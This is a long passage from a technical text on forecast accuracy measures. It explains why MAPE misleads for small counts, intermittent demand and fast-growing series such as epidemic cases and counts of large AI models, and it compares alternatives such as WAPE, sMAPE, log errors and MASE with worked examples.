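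At very small means, the forecast with the lowest MAPE can be a poor one. For example, suppose a product sells two units a day on average, with no sales on 13.5% of days. The table leaves out those days and shows how the remaining days contribute to the MAPE of two forecasts, one of 2 units every day and the other of 1 unit every day. Each contribution is the share of days times the APE, in percentage points.

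| Units sold | Share of remaining days | APE of forecasting 2 | Contribution | APE of forecasting 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 100% | 31.3 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 31.3% | 0% | 0.0 | 50% | 15.7 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 33% | 7.0 | 67% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 50% | 5.2 | 75% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 60% | 2.5 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.4% | 67% | 0.9 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 71% or more | 0.4 | 86% or more | 0.5 |
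| MAPE | | | 47.3% | | 42.3% |

Forecasting the true mean of 2 gives a MAPE of 47%, while forecasting 1 gives 42%. Days with one sale and days with two are equally common, but missing by one unit is a 100% error when the actual is one and a 50% error when it is two. That difference outweighs the advantage a forecast of 2 has on days with three or more sales. The mean absolute error over all days, including those with no sales, is 1.08 units for a forecast of 2 and 1.27 for a forecast of 1, which reverses the ranking.

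MAPE usually favours forecasts that are too low, but for the slowest products, dropping the zeros makes it favour forecasts that are far too high. The smallest possible actual is then 1, so no forecast below 1 can have the lowest MAPE. Blue Yonder gives the example of a product that sells once in a hundred days on average. A forecast of the true rate, 0.01 a day, has a MAPE of 99%, while a forecast of one sale every day has a MAPE of 0.25%. A shop that restocked using the second forecast would order a hundred times what it sells.

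The lowest achievable MAPE therefore rises and then falls as sales increase. It is 0.25% at 0.01 sales a day, 2.5% at 0.1, 23% at 1, 42% at 2, 29% at 10 and 8% at 100. Lewis's fixed cut-offs do not adjust for this.

### Rating a forecast against its noise floor

Tichy and colleagues show that the noise floor can easily mislead a company that compares its departments. They used data from M5, a forecasting competition based on Walmart's daily sales, to construct an artificial forecast for which sales are Poisson counts with the forecast as their mean. The forecast is equally good for every product, but its WAPE is 37% in one food department and 77% in one hobby department because hobby items sell more slowly. Its mean absolute error is 0.90 units for the food items and 0.24 for the hobby items. A manager would therefore want better hobby forecasts when judging by WAPE and better food forecasts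 when judging by absolute error, although neither can be improved.

Their remedy is to compare each forecast with the best accuracy possible at its sales rate. The analyst sorts the cases into groups with similar forecasts, such as all forecasts between 6 and 10 units a day. Sorting by forecast rather than by actual sales matters because days with unusually high sales are mostly days when sales beat the forecast, so even a perfect forecast would look too low in a group of high-sales days. The analyst then compares the error in each group with the error a perfect Poisson forecast would have there.

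Because no real forecast is perfect, Tichy and colleagues also define grades. For a forecast of 10 units, perfect means that the outcomes have a variance of 10. They call a variance of 18 excellent, 26 good, 37 OK and 136 unacceptable, with two more grades in between. For other forecasts $\mu$, they scale the variance by the rule

$$\text{variance} = \mu + f\mu^{1.5}$$

where $f$ is fixed by the grade. An exponent of 1 would suit noise that is independent across sales, and an exponent of 2 would suit noise that moves all sales together, as when bad weather keeps everyone at home. Supermarkets have some of each, so they settled on 1.5. Each group gets a score between 0% (unacceptable) and 100% (perfect), and the overall rating is the average, weighted by the number of cases.

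The ratings can reverse the WAPE ranking. A machine-learning model had a lower WAPE in the food department (57%) than in a household department (66%), but food also got the lower rating: 65% ("good") against 76% ("excellent"). For Blue Yonder's own forecasts at Sainsbury's, which covered more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day, WAPE ranged from 37% for fresh food to 75% for non-food items. Their ratings were 89% and 79%, both "excellent". Tichy and colleagues work for Blue Yonder and chose the cut-offs themselves, partly so that a forecast of the same number for every product would count as "insufficient". The labels are therefore a matter of judgement, but the finding that most of the gap between 37% and 75% comes from sales rates doesn't depend on them.

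An error below the Poisson floor needs explaining, and Tichy and colleagues list several possible causes. The group may be too small (they distrust groups with fewer than about 100 cases), or empty shelves may have limited sales on the days of highest demand. A forecast that is consistently too high or too low can also land in the wrong group and be compared with the wrong floor. The analyst may also have scored the model on the data used to fit it.

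Where the Poisson model is clearly wrong, as with the tiles, a forecaster can estimate the floor from the errors of a naive forecast, as *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* recommends. If demand is independent noise around a steady level, the naive error is the difference between two noisy values, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the noise. For normal noise, the lowest achievable mean absolute error is then about 71% of the naive forecast's. This estimate isn't reliable if demand has a trend or seasonality, because the naive error then includes changes that a better method could predict.

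### A case with twelve counts

Published estimates of AI model counts show how zeros and small counts affect a MAPE. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed certain levels of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments use such levels to decide which models to regulate, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ operations. To check their method, Kumar and Manning ran it for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the actual counts. Each cell below gives the median estimate, then the actual count.

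| Training compute above | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 1 / 2 | 13 / 9 | 29 / 29 | 54 / 54 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 8 / 8 | 22 / 19 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |

Four of the twelve actuals are zero, so those cells have no APE. Of the other eight forecasts, four are exact, and the rest have APEs of 50%, 44%, 33% and 16%. The eight APEs add up to 144%, which gives a MAPE of 18%. The absolute errors add up to 9 models out of 128, a WAPE of 7%.

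The maximum APE, 50%, comes from estimating one model when there were two. This missing model adds more to the MAPE than the three extra models in the estimate of 22 or the four extra in the estimate of 13. If the estimate had been two, the MAPE would have been 12%.

The estimates for all four zeros were exactly right, so dropping them makes the method look worse. If they counted as errors of 0%, the MAPE over all twelve cells would be 12%. scikit-learn's function would also return 12%, because zero divided by a tiny number is still zero. But if one of those four estimates had been one model instead of none, the function would have returned about $4 \times 10^{16}$%. The four correct zeros are weak evidence of skill, because the model's 90% interval in each of those cells ran from zero to zero.

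None of these figures comes from a test on new data. Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include every year in the table, and they chose the ranges of two important settings by looking at past values. A model should do well on years that helped to shape it, so the fact that every actual value fell within the model's 90% interval is weaker evidence for their forecasts than they suggest.

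The noise floor supports the same conclusion. If the eight non-zero counts had varied like Poisson counts around the median estimates, the absolute errors would have totaled about 22 models on average, a WAPE of roughly 17%. The actual total was 9. We would expect an error that far below the floor if the forecasting model had been fitted to the same data. This is only a rough check, because there are just eight cells, they overlap (an AI model above $10^{25}$ counts in all three rows), and the number of large AI models may vary less than a Poisson count.

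The count for 2024 comes closest to a new test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fitting. Their model estimated 23 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2024, and the database they compared it with had 24, an error of 4%. But they had set the size of the year's largest model to its recorded value.

### Intermittent demand

*A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) calls demand intermittent if many periods have none, and lumpy if order sizes also vary widely. Spare parts are the usual example. An airline rarely needs a new jet engine, but it may lose a lot of money if none is available. For such products, most of the data are zeros, and neither MAPE nor the usual absolute measures are reliable for choosing a useful forecast.

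Suppose a part sells one unit in a random 20% of periods and none in the rest. A planner needs the true mean, 0.2 units per period, to work out how many parts to buy over a year. Three constant forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast for every period | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | MAPE with zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |

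Because the median outcome is zero, a forecast of zero gives the lowest absolute error, and also the lowest WAPE and mean absolute scaled error (MASE). MAPE with the zeros dropped gives a perfect score to a forecast five times too high. Of these measures, only squared error is lowest for the true mean, so Hewamalage and colleagues usually prefer squared errors for intermittent series. An all-zero forecast can also score best for products that aren't especially slow-selling, since the median of a Poisson count is zero whenever its mean is below about 0.69.

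Prestwich and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that planners use. They simulated 100,000 periods of almost exactly this demand and compared exponential smoothing, a version of Croston's method, and a forecast of zero for every period. Exponential smoothing updates a running average after every period. Croston's method keeps separate running averages of the order size and the gap between orders, and divides the average size by the average gap. The zero forecast had the lowest absolute error, at 0.20, against 0.32 for each of the others. Croston's method had the lowest squared error, at 0.163, against 0.169 for smoothing and 0.202 for the zero forecast. With the zeros dropped, smoothing had a slightly lower MAPE than Croston's method, at 79.8% against 80.1%.

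They concluded that most measures rank forecasting methods incorrectly on intermittent demand. This depends on their stated assumption that Croston's method is better than smoothing, and smoothing is better than forecasting zero. They base that order on practitioners' preference for Croston's method over decades. A reader who doubts that Croston's method is better than smoothing has less reason to reject a measure that ranks it second. The case against the zero forecast is much stronger, because nobody can manage a stock of spare parts with it.

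Squared error also proved unreliable in their experiments when demand came in streaks. They propose comparing each forecast with the underlying mean demand instead of the actual demand in that period. The percentage error is then defined as long as the mean is above zero, and in the simulation it was 16% for Croston's method, 37% for smoothing and 100% for the zero forecast. However, the true mean is known only in a simulation. With real data, the analyst has to estimate it, for example with a moving average, and may favor whichever forecast is most like that estimate.

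Martin and colleagues avoid this by measuring what the errors would cost. In one of their examples, customers order eight units in period 9. Model A forecasts all eight one period early, while Model B forecasts only four, also one period early. MAPE is infinite for both. The mean absolute error over the 14 periods is 1.14 for A and 0.86 for B, because A's mistake counts twice, as eight units too many in period 8 and eight too few in period 9. But in a warehouse, A's eight units would wait on the shelf for one period, while B would leave customers four units short.

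Their measure treats forecasts as deliveries and demand as withdrawals, and adds a penalty for each unit in stock or missing, for as long as it stays that way. With a weight of 0.75 on shortages and 0.25 on storage, A scores 0.14 and B scores 2.00. The user chooses the weights, and a higher weight on storage raises A's score and lowers B's. Before using the measure, a company therefore has to work out how much a missing part costs it compared with one in stock.

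## Counts that grow fast

When a count grows quickly, a small error in the forecast growth rate becomes a large error in the count within a few years. This problem affects forecasts made early in an epidemic and forecasts of the number of large AI models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, an average growth factor of about 2.1 a year. With counts like these, MAPE penalises a forecast that is too high far more than one that is too low by the same ratio. Scoring the logarithms of the counts removes this imbalance, though it has drawbacks.

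### How an error in the growth rate compounds

Suppose a count starts at $a_0$ and grows by a factor of $g$ each year. A forecaster knows the starting value but expects a growth factor of $rg$, so $r$ is the ratio of the forecast growth factor to the true one. After $h$ years the forecast is $a_0(rg)^h$ and the actual is $a_0g^h$. Dividing one by the other leaves $r^h$, so the percentage error, with its sign, is

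$$100 \times (r^h - 1)$$

The true growth factor cancels out of the percentage error, so a forecaster whose yearly growth factor is 10% too high will be 10% too high after one year, 61% after five and 159% after ten, however fast the count grows. Fast-growing counts are still harder to forecast, because many people could misjudge the growth factor of a new market by 50%, which few would do for a steady one.

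A count starts at 100 and doubles every year. One forecaster expects it to triple, so $r$ is 1.5. Another expects it to grow by a factor of 4/3, so $r$ is 1/1.5. Both forecasts are off by a factor of 1.5, so the size of the log error, $|\ln(f/a)|$, shown in the last column, is the same for both.

| Year | Actual | Forecast of tripling | APE | Forecast of growth by 4/3 | APE | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
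| 1 | 200 | 300 | 50% | 133 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 400 | 900 | 125% | 178 | 56% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 800 | 2,700 | 237.5% | 237 | 70% | 1.22 |
| Mean | | | 137.5% | | 53% | 0.81 |

The forecast of tripling has a MAPE of 137.5% and the slower forecast 53%. The gap widens with time because a low forecast's error cannot exceed 100%. Even a forecast of no growth has a MAPE of only 71%, about half that of the tripling forecast, although by the third year it is too low by a factor of 8 and the tripling forecast is too high by a factor of 3.4.

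Absolute error and WAPE also favour the slower forecast, whose WAPE is 61% against 179% for the forecast of tripling, and both measures depend mostly on the last year. The forecast of tripling misses by a total of 2,500 units over three years, with 1,900 in the third year and 100 in the first. MAPE gives the three years equal weight, although the third still contributes most because its percentage error is the largest. The log error after $h$ years is $h$ times $|\ln r|$, so it grows linearly with $h$ and is the same for both forecasters.

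Even when errors don't compound, MAPE and WAPE can also disagree, as they did for the shop's five products. A miss of 200 units adds the same amount to WAPE in any year, but the percentage error that goes into MAPE is 100% in the first year and 25% in the third.

The same conflict arises between places of different sizes. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares MAPE with a loss function that gives large areas more weight. In its baseline scenario, every area has the same APE. When errors shrink everywhere except in the smallest area, MAPE rises from 2 to 2.5 while the weighted loss falls from 11.08 to 2.9. When errors generally shrink but grow sharply in the largest area, MAPE falls to 1.97 while the weighted loss rises to 18.19. The two measures therefore rank the three scenarios in opposite order. The paper acknowledges that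 its losses, unlike percentages, have no intuitive interpretation.

### The log accuracy ratio

In a 2015 paper on MAPE's bias toward low forecasts, Tofallis proposes replacing the percentage error with the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual. This log accuracy ratio is 0.69 when the forecast is twice the actual and −0.69 when it is half. For small errors it is almost the same as the percentage error (a forecast that is 5% too high has a log error of 0.049), so a firm with steady demand would hardly notice the change.

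In simulations, Tofallis found the log ratio far superior to MAPE for choosing between models. He generated the data by multiplying the true value by a random factor, so the scatter grew with the size of the quantity. This favours a log measure, because logarithms turn multiplicative errors into additive ones. Many growing counts behave roughly this way, since errors in their growth multiply. The result is weaker evidence for series whose errors stay the same size as the series grows.

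Tofallis also proves that fitting a model by least squares on the log ratio makes it predict the geometric mean. For a single forecast $x$ and $n$ equally likely outcomes $y_i$, the forecaster minimises $\sum_i(\ln x - \ln y_i)^2$. The mean minimises a sum of squares, so the best $\ln x$ is the mean of the $\ln y_i$, and

$$x = (y_1 y_2 \cdots y_n)^{1/n}$$

If sales will be either 50 or 150 with equal chances, the forecast with the lowest expected squared log error is about 87. The average outcome is 100, and the forecast with the lowest expected APE is 50. If the analyst averages absolute log errors instead of squared ones, the best forecast is the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

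Neither the squared nor the absolute log error targets the mean. In the lognormal example with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.28, both are lowest for a forecast of 1. A company that adds up many such forecasts to plan its total purchases would buy 22% too little on average, compared with 53% too little using the MAPE-optimal forecast.

Log errors are also hard to explain in a meeting. One remedy is to convert the average back with $e^{\text{error}} - 1$, which turns the 0.81 in the table into 125%. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) use this conversion in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* and point out that it equals the APE only when the forecast is at or above the actual. If the forecast is half the actual, the conversion gives 100% but the APE is 50%. Anyone reporting the converted figure should therefore avoid calling it a MAPE. The log ratio is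 also used outside business, as in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018), published in the journal *Space Weather*.

### Epidemic forecasts on a log scale

The most detailed case for logarithms comes from epidemiology. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that early outbreaks grow roughly exponentially, so a forecaster's task is to estimate a growth rate. If the forecast average growth rate is wrong by $\epsilon$ per day, the size of the log error after $t$ days is $\epsilon t$, whether the rate is too high or too low. The absolute error for a rate that is too low is $e^{-\epsilon t}$ times the error for one that is too high. In the doubling example, that factor is 563/1,900 in the third year, or 0.30. The two APEs, 70% and 237.5%, have the same ratio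 because both errors are divided by the same actual value, so using APE does not correct the imbalance.

Epidemic forecasters usually publish a distribution as a set of quantiles. Evaluators score these with the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to distributions and is also in units of cases. Bosse and colleagues take logarithms of the quantiles and the outcome before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of the score instead rewards overconfidence. In their simulation, a forecaster could get the best expected score by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1. They warn that dividing the score by the value observed later can also reward dishonest forecasts, for much the same reason that APE rewards low ones. Dividing by the last value known at the forecast origin does not have this problem.

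They tested the idea on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams every week. Their data cover seven models, 32 locations and 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022, with forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They removed about 13% of the observations as reporting anomalies. They also removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because these were so extreme that they dominated the averages, though they say that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts. The rankings therefore don't reflect the models' most extreme errors.

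On the original scale, the score was roughly proportional to the forecast median raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. A two-week forecast of 100,000 cases would therefore have a score about 3,000 times as large as a forecast of 10 cases, so large countries and epidemic peaks dominate the average. After the log transformation, the smaller forecast had the worse expected score, but only by a factor of about 2. Taking square roots, which suits Poisson counts, still left the two scores differing by more than a factor of ten.

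For any single forecast target, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. The rankings differed noticeably once Bosse and colleagues averaged over dates and countries, and the agreement weakened at longer horizons. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales. For cases, one model, ILM-EKF, did better on the log scale because that scale penalized its overshoots less. The Hub's simple baseline did worse on the log scale because its prediction intervals often reached down to zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms. A government would have chosen the ensemble on either scale, but the choice of scale could have changed which of the other models a team decided to keep.

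### Zeros and full hospitals

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an analyst with zeros in the data must add a constant to every forecast and actual value before taking logs. Bosse and colleagues added 1. Their rule of thumb is that the constant has little effect on values more than five times its size and a negligible effect on values more than fifty times its size. For smaller values, the choice of constant can determine the result. The table compares a forecast of 4 cases when none occurred with a forecast of 20,000 when 10,000 occurred.

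| Constant added | Log error, 4 against 0 | Log error, 20,000 against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.29 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With a constant of 1, an error of four cases that never occurred can count for more than twice as much as an error of ten thousand. In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest locations the most weight, while a very large constant reproduced the weighting of the original scale. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting the average score by location for several constants and choosing one whose weights match what the user cares about. But this choice can change the rankings, and a rival may suspect that the analyst made it for that purpose.

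A deeper objection is that the size of a miss often matters more than its ratio. A hospital group that plans for 1,000 patients and receives 2,000 is short 1,000 beds, while one that plans for 10 and receives 20 is short only 10, yet the log error is 0.69 in both cases. Some of the researchers who developed the weighted interval score argue that it should give more weight to places with many cases, since those matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues answer that officials may also need warning when cases begin to rise from a low level, which absolute errors barely reflect. They recommend using the log scale alongside the original one, and suggest that users could combine both in a weighted sum.

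Absolute error is the better guide for a hospital with a fixed number of beds, because the harm from a shortage depends on the number of patients. Log error is better for judging whether a method captures how an epidemic spreads. MAPE suits neither purpose, because it gives less weight to the large misses that matter to the hospital and treats equal errors in growth unequally.

### What percentage errors showed for COVID-19 deaths

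*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used percentage errors to compare death forecasts around the world. The evaluators screened 386 models and kept the seven that covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead and had published dated copies of their old forecasts. Most modelling groups had not kept such a public record, so outsiders could not check their accuracy. The evaluators worked at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which produced one of the seven models, but they released their data and code.

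For forecasts made in October 2020, the pooled error rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. At six weeks, individual models' errors ranged from about 7% to 13%. At twelve weeks, the most accurate models were the University of Southern California's SIKJalpha, at 23.7%, and IHME's, at 24.6%, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Delphi model was at 36.4%. The six-week error was 11.4% in high-income countries and 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many models missed the winter surge.

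Friedman and colleagues use MAPE to mean median, rather than mean, absolute percentage error. They chose the median because a few series contained enormous errors, and in earlier months several models had drastically overestimated deaths, especially in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The 26.9% therefore does not show how large the largest errors were. They also note that a forecast of three deaths where one occurred is a 200% error but matters little for policy, while absolute errors would let a few large epidemics dominate the comparison.

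The 1.0% at one week is low partly because the forecasts were for cumulative deaths. Suppose a country has recorded 10,000 deaths, and a model predicts 300 more next week when 200 occur. The model is 50% too high for the week, but its total of 10,300 is only 1.0% above the actual 10,200. Friedman and colleagues also shifted every forecast to match the recorded total on its release date, so each started with no error. These were reasonable choices for comparing models that used different data, but the 1.0% shows little about whether the models could predict next week's deaths.

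A later evaluation of new cases found much higher errors. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) reports the true mean APE for 51 models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had listed between July 2020 and January 2022. Most had a MAPE of just under 25% at one week and about 50% at four weeks. At four weeks, around two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast that cases would stay the same. These higher figures are not evidence that forecasting got worse, because the two studies measured different things. The later one used new counts instead of cumulative ones, and cases instead of deaths, which lag behind cases and are easier to predict. It also used a mean, which extreme errors affect much more than a median.

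Extreme errors affected the means. One group of models, which combined epidemic equations with machine learning, had an average MAPE of 1,421% from February to July 2021, compared with 74% for the forecast of no change. An average that large must come from forecasts that were many times too high. Infections also fell to very low levels during this period, so the actual values in the denominator were small.

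### Missed turning points

Most models of new cases extend the recent trend, so they fail when the trend changes. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams for the country, its states and its counties. They sorted the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person infected. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks.

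The teams' prediction intervals were also too narrow. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the teams' intervals contained it less than 50% of the time. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

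Other evaluations found much the same. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, forecasts tended to be too high at peaks and too low at the start of waves, although the observed peaks still fell within the published intervals. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that accuracy fell whenever US hospital admissions for influenza changed rapidly. Over the 2022–23 season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% of the time four weeks ahead. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a rare success, in which two models that simulated individual people predicted a fall in Polish cases. Both teams had drawn heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland, which gave them information about the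 coming change that a trend could not provide.

MAPE penalizes some missed turning points more than others. Suppose weekly cases are steady at 1,000 and a model predicts 1,000 for the next week, but they double to 2,000. The error is 50%. Later, cases have doubled to 8,000 in a week and the same model predicts 16,000 for the next week, but they stay at 8,000. This time the error is 100%.

| Mistake | Forecast | Actual | Absolute error | APE | Log error |
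|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed peak | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Missed start of a wave | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.69 |

The missed start has half the APE of the missed peak and an eighth of its absolute error, yet it may do more harm, since a warning helps officials most before the wave arrives. Bosse and colleagues saw this pattern in real forecasts for Germany. On the original scale, the missed peak of May 2022 added heavily to the ensemble's score, while the missed upswing of July 2021 added little. The upswing had much more weight on the log scale.

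A model's average error can also be low because its forecasts didn't cover a turning point. In the comparison by Chharia and colleagues, the best model had a MAPE of 5%, and the next best had 31%. But the best model's forecasts covered only a short period in which cases never changed direction, and they stopped after the second wave. Chharia and colleagues add that a model that is always 20% too low but predicts the timing correctly may be more useful than one with a 5% error that puts the peak two weeks late.

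### Actual values that change later

Health agencies often publish a count before all the reports have arrived and raise it later, which epidemiologists call backfill. The revision changes the denominator of every APE for that period. Suppose the final count will be 1,000, but the agency has only 800 reports when an analyst scores the forecasts. A forecast of 1,000 then has an APE of 25%, and a forecast of 800 has an APE of zero. Once the remaining reports arrive, the first forecast has an APE of zero and the second has an APE of 20%, so their ranking reverses. If a share $s$ of the final count has arrived, a forecast of the final count has an APE of $1/s - 1$, which is 11% when $s = 0.9$ and 100% when $s = 0.5$.

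Growth makes the problem worse because the newest counts are the largest and the least complete. In the doubling example, if half of the third year's count is still missing, the published series is 200, 400, 400, and growth seems to have stopped. The MAPE of the tripling forecast rises from 137.5% to 250%, while the MAPE of the slower forecast falls from 53% to 43%. A forecaster who fits a model to the incomplete series will also predict too little growth, and the forecast will look accurate until the missing reports come in.

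The size of the revisions varies widely between sources. Tang and colleagues found that Massachusetts had usually recorded more than 90% of a day's COVID-19 cases within a week. Insurance claims for COVID-19 took about 60 days to reach 90% in several north-eastern states, and more than 180 days to settle in most states. For Massachusetts cases, the figure available after one day had an average log error of 2.56 against the count at two weeks, which Tang and colleagues convert to a relative error of about 1,190%. Because early counts are too low, that log error corresponds to a first figure of about 8% of the later one, or an APE of 92%. Revisions can also lower a count. *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* reports changes of up to 25% in either direction for influenza-like illness, for as long as 40 weeks.

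Counts of AI models have a similar delay. Epoch AI's database shows slightly fewer notable models with known training compute each year since 2021, but a copy from a year earlier showed the decline starting even sooner. Models can qualify years after release, for example by reaching 1,000 citations, and details of their training may emerge late. Kumar and Manning's estimate of 23 has an APE of 4% against the 2024 count of 24 that they used. If late additions raised that count to 30, the APE would rise to 23%.

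Waiting for every correction would delay an evaluation indefinitely, so analysts fix a version of the data and state its date. Tang and colleagues wait 14 days for Massachusetts cases and 60 for insurance claims, because a longer wait gives more complete counts but means training their model on older reporting patterns. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* uses the data available on 26 July 2022, a month after the last day it evaluates, and acknowledges that some recent values may have changed since.

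That study also gave its models the corrected data as inputs, to see how they would perform if final figures were available immediately. Such a backtest can answer a scientific question, but it overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* therefore gives each model only the figures available on the forecast date. This requires an archive of old versions of the data, which many agencies don't keep. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes one that stores each value with the day the events happened and the day the value was issued, so an analyst can recover the figures available on any given day.

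An analyst can also test whether revisions to the case counts affect the conclusions. Lopez and colleagues removed every week whose count had changed by April 2022 and repeated their analysis of the epidemic phases. The results barely changed, so revisions do not explain why the forecasts failed when cases were rising or falling quickly.

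## Alternatives to MAPE and what each one costs

Most replacements for MAPE either divide the errors by something other than the actual value or average them differently. Each removes some of MAPE's defects but adds at least one of its own, so the choice depends on the data and the forecast's purpose. The common replacements are WAPE, the median APE, sMAPE, errors scaled by past data, ratios to a benchmark, and the log error, which suits fast-growing counts.

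### WAPE and the median APE

WAPE divides the sum of the absolute errors by total actual sales, so a single month or product with no sales doesn't make it undefined. The drawback is that the largest series largely determine the result.

| Product | Forecast | Actual | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Small | 200 | 100 | 100% |

The MAPE is 52.5%, but the WAPE is 600 divided by 10,100, or 5.9%. A perfect forecast for the small product would lower the WAPE only to 5.0%.

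Some analysts compute a WAPE for each series and then average the results. *Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) does this for a German premium car maker, with a six-month horizon. For the two products above, this version again gives 52.5%, because both products have equal weight. It is also undefined if any product sells nothing during the test period. A reader who sees "WAPE" or "weighted MAPE" needs to know whether the analyst added up the errors across series or averaged the percentages.

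A single huge error can't distort the median APE, which is useful when the error comes from a month with sales close to zero. But the median also hides large errors that matter.

| Method | APEs over five months | Median APE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 5%, 10%, 18%, 200%, 400% | 18% | 127% |

Method B has the lower median APE, and would still have it if its two largest errors were ten times as large.

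Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found a similar conflict in the records of a European maker of household and personal care products. Software forecast the next month's demand for 412 products, and experts then changed 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts. On those forecasts, the experts' changes lowered the median APE from 25.0% to 20.0% but raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9%. The MAPE still rose, from 34.5% to 37.2%, when the most extreme 2% of errors were left out. A manager judging whether the experts were worth their time would reach opposite conclusions from the two measures.

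### The "symmetric" MAPE

sMAPE divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{200\,|f_i-a_i|}{|f_i|+|a_i|}$$

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) limits each error to 200%, so one tiny actual can't dominate the average. It gives the same score, 67%, to a forecast of twice the actual and a forecast of half the actual. But Goodwin and Lawton showed in 1999 that it scores forecasts differently when they miss by the same amount above and below the actual. If the actual is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%.

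| Forecast | APE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 10.5% |

The difference grows with the size of the miss. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 200 has an sMAPE of 67% and a forecast of zero has 200%, although both miss by 100 units. For a given actual value, sMAPE therefore favours forecasts that are too high. The name is misleading, and *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) still describes the measure as treating positive and negative errors equally.

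The upper limit also causes a problem. A forecast ten times too high scores 164% and one a hundred times too high scores 196%, so making a very bad forecast much worse adds little to its sMAPE. A forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes can also have a worse expected score than one at either extreme. If sales will be either 50 or 150 with equal probability, a forecast of 100 has an expected sMAPE of 53%, while forecasts of 50 and 150 each have 50%.

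Negative values cause a further problem. An early version of sMAPE had no absolute values in the denominator, so a forecast of 1% for a share return of −3% would score −400%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that a negative value is odd for a measure meant to be an absolute error. The current formula gives 200%, as it does for any forecast with the wrong sign.

### Hyndman and Koehler's case for scaled errors

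Hyndman and Koehler argued in 2006 that all the measures then in common use could fail on ordinary data. They applied four simple methods to three real series: the Disney returns and lubricant sales mentioned earlier, and series N0472 from M3, a large forecasting competition. The methods were the historical mean, the naive forecast and two kinds of exponential smoothing.

The zeros in the Disney and lubricant series rule out percentage errors. Measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period cannot always be computed for N0472, because that series sometimes has the same value twice in a row. The naive forecast is then exactly right, so the denominator is zero. Hyndman and Koehler introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and it was the only measure in the paper that worked for all three series.

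MASE takes its divisor from the past. With $T$ periods of history and forecasts for the next $H$ periods, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|f_{T+h}-a_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|a_t-a_{t-m}|}$$

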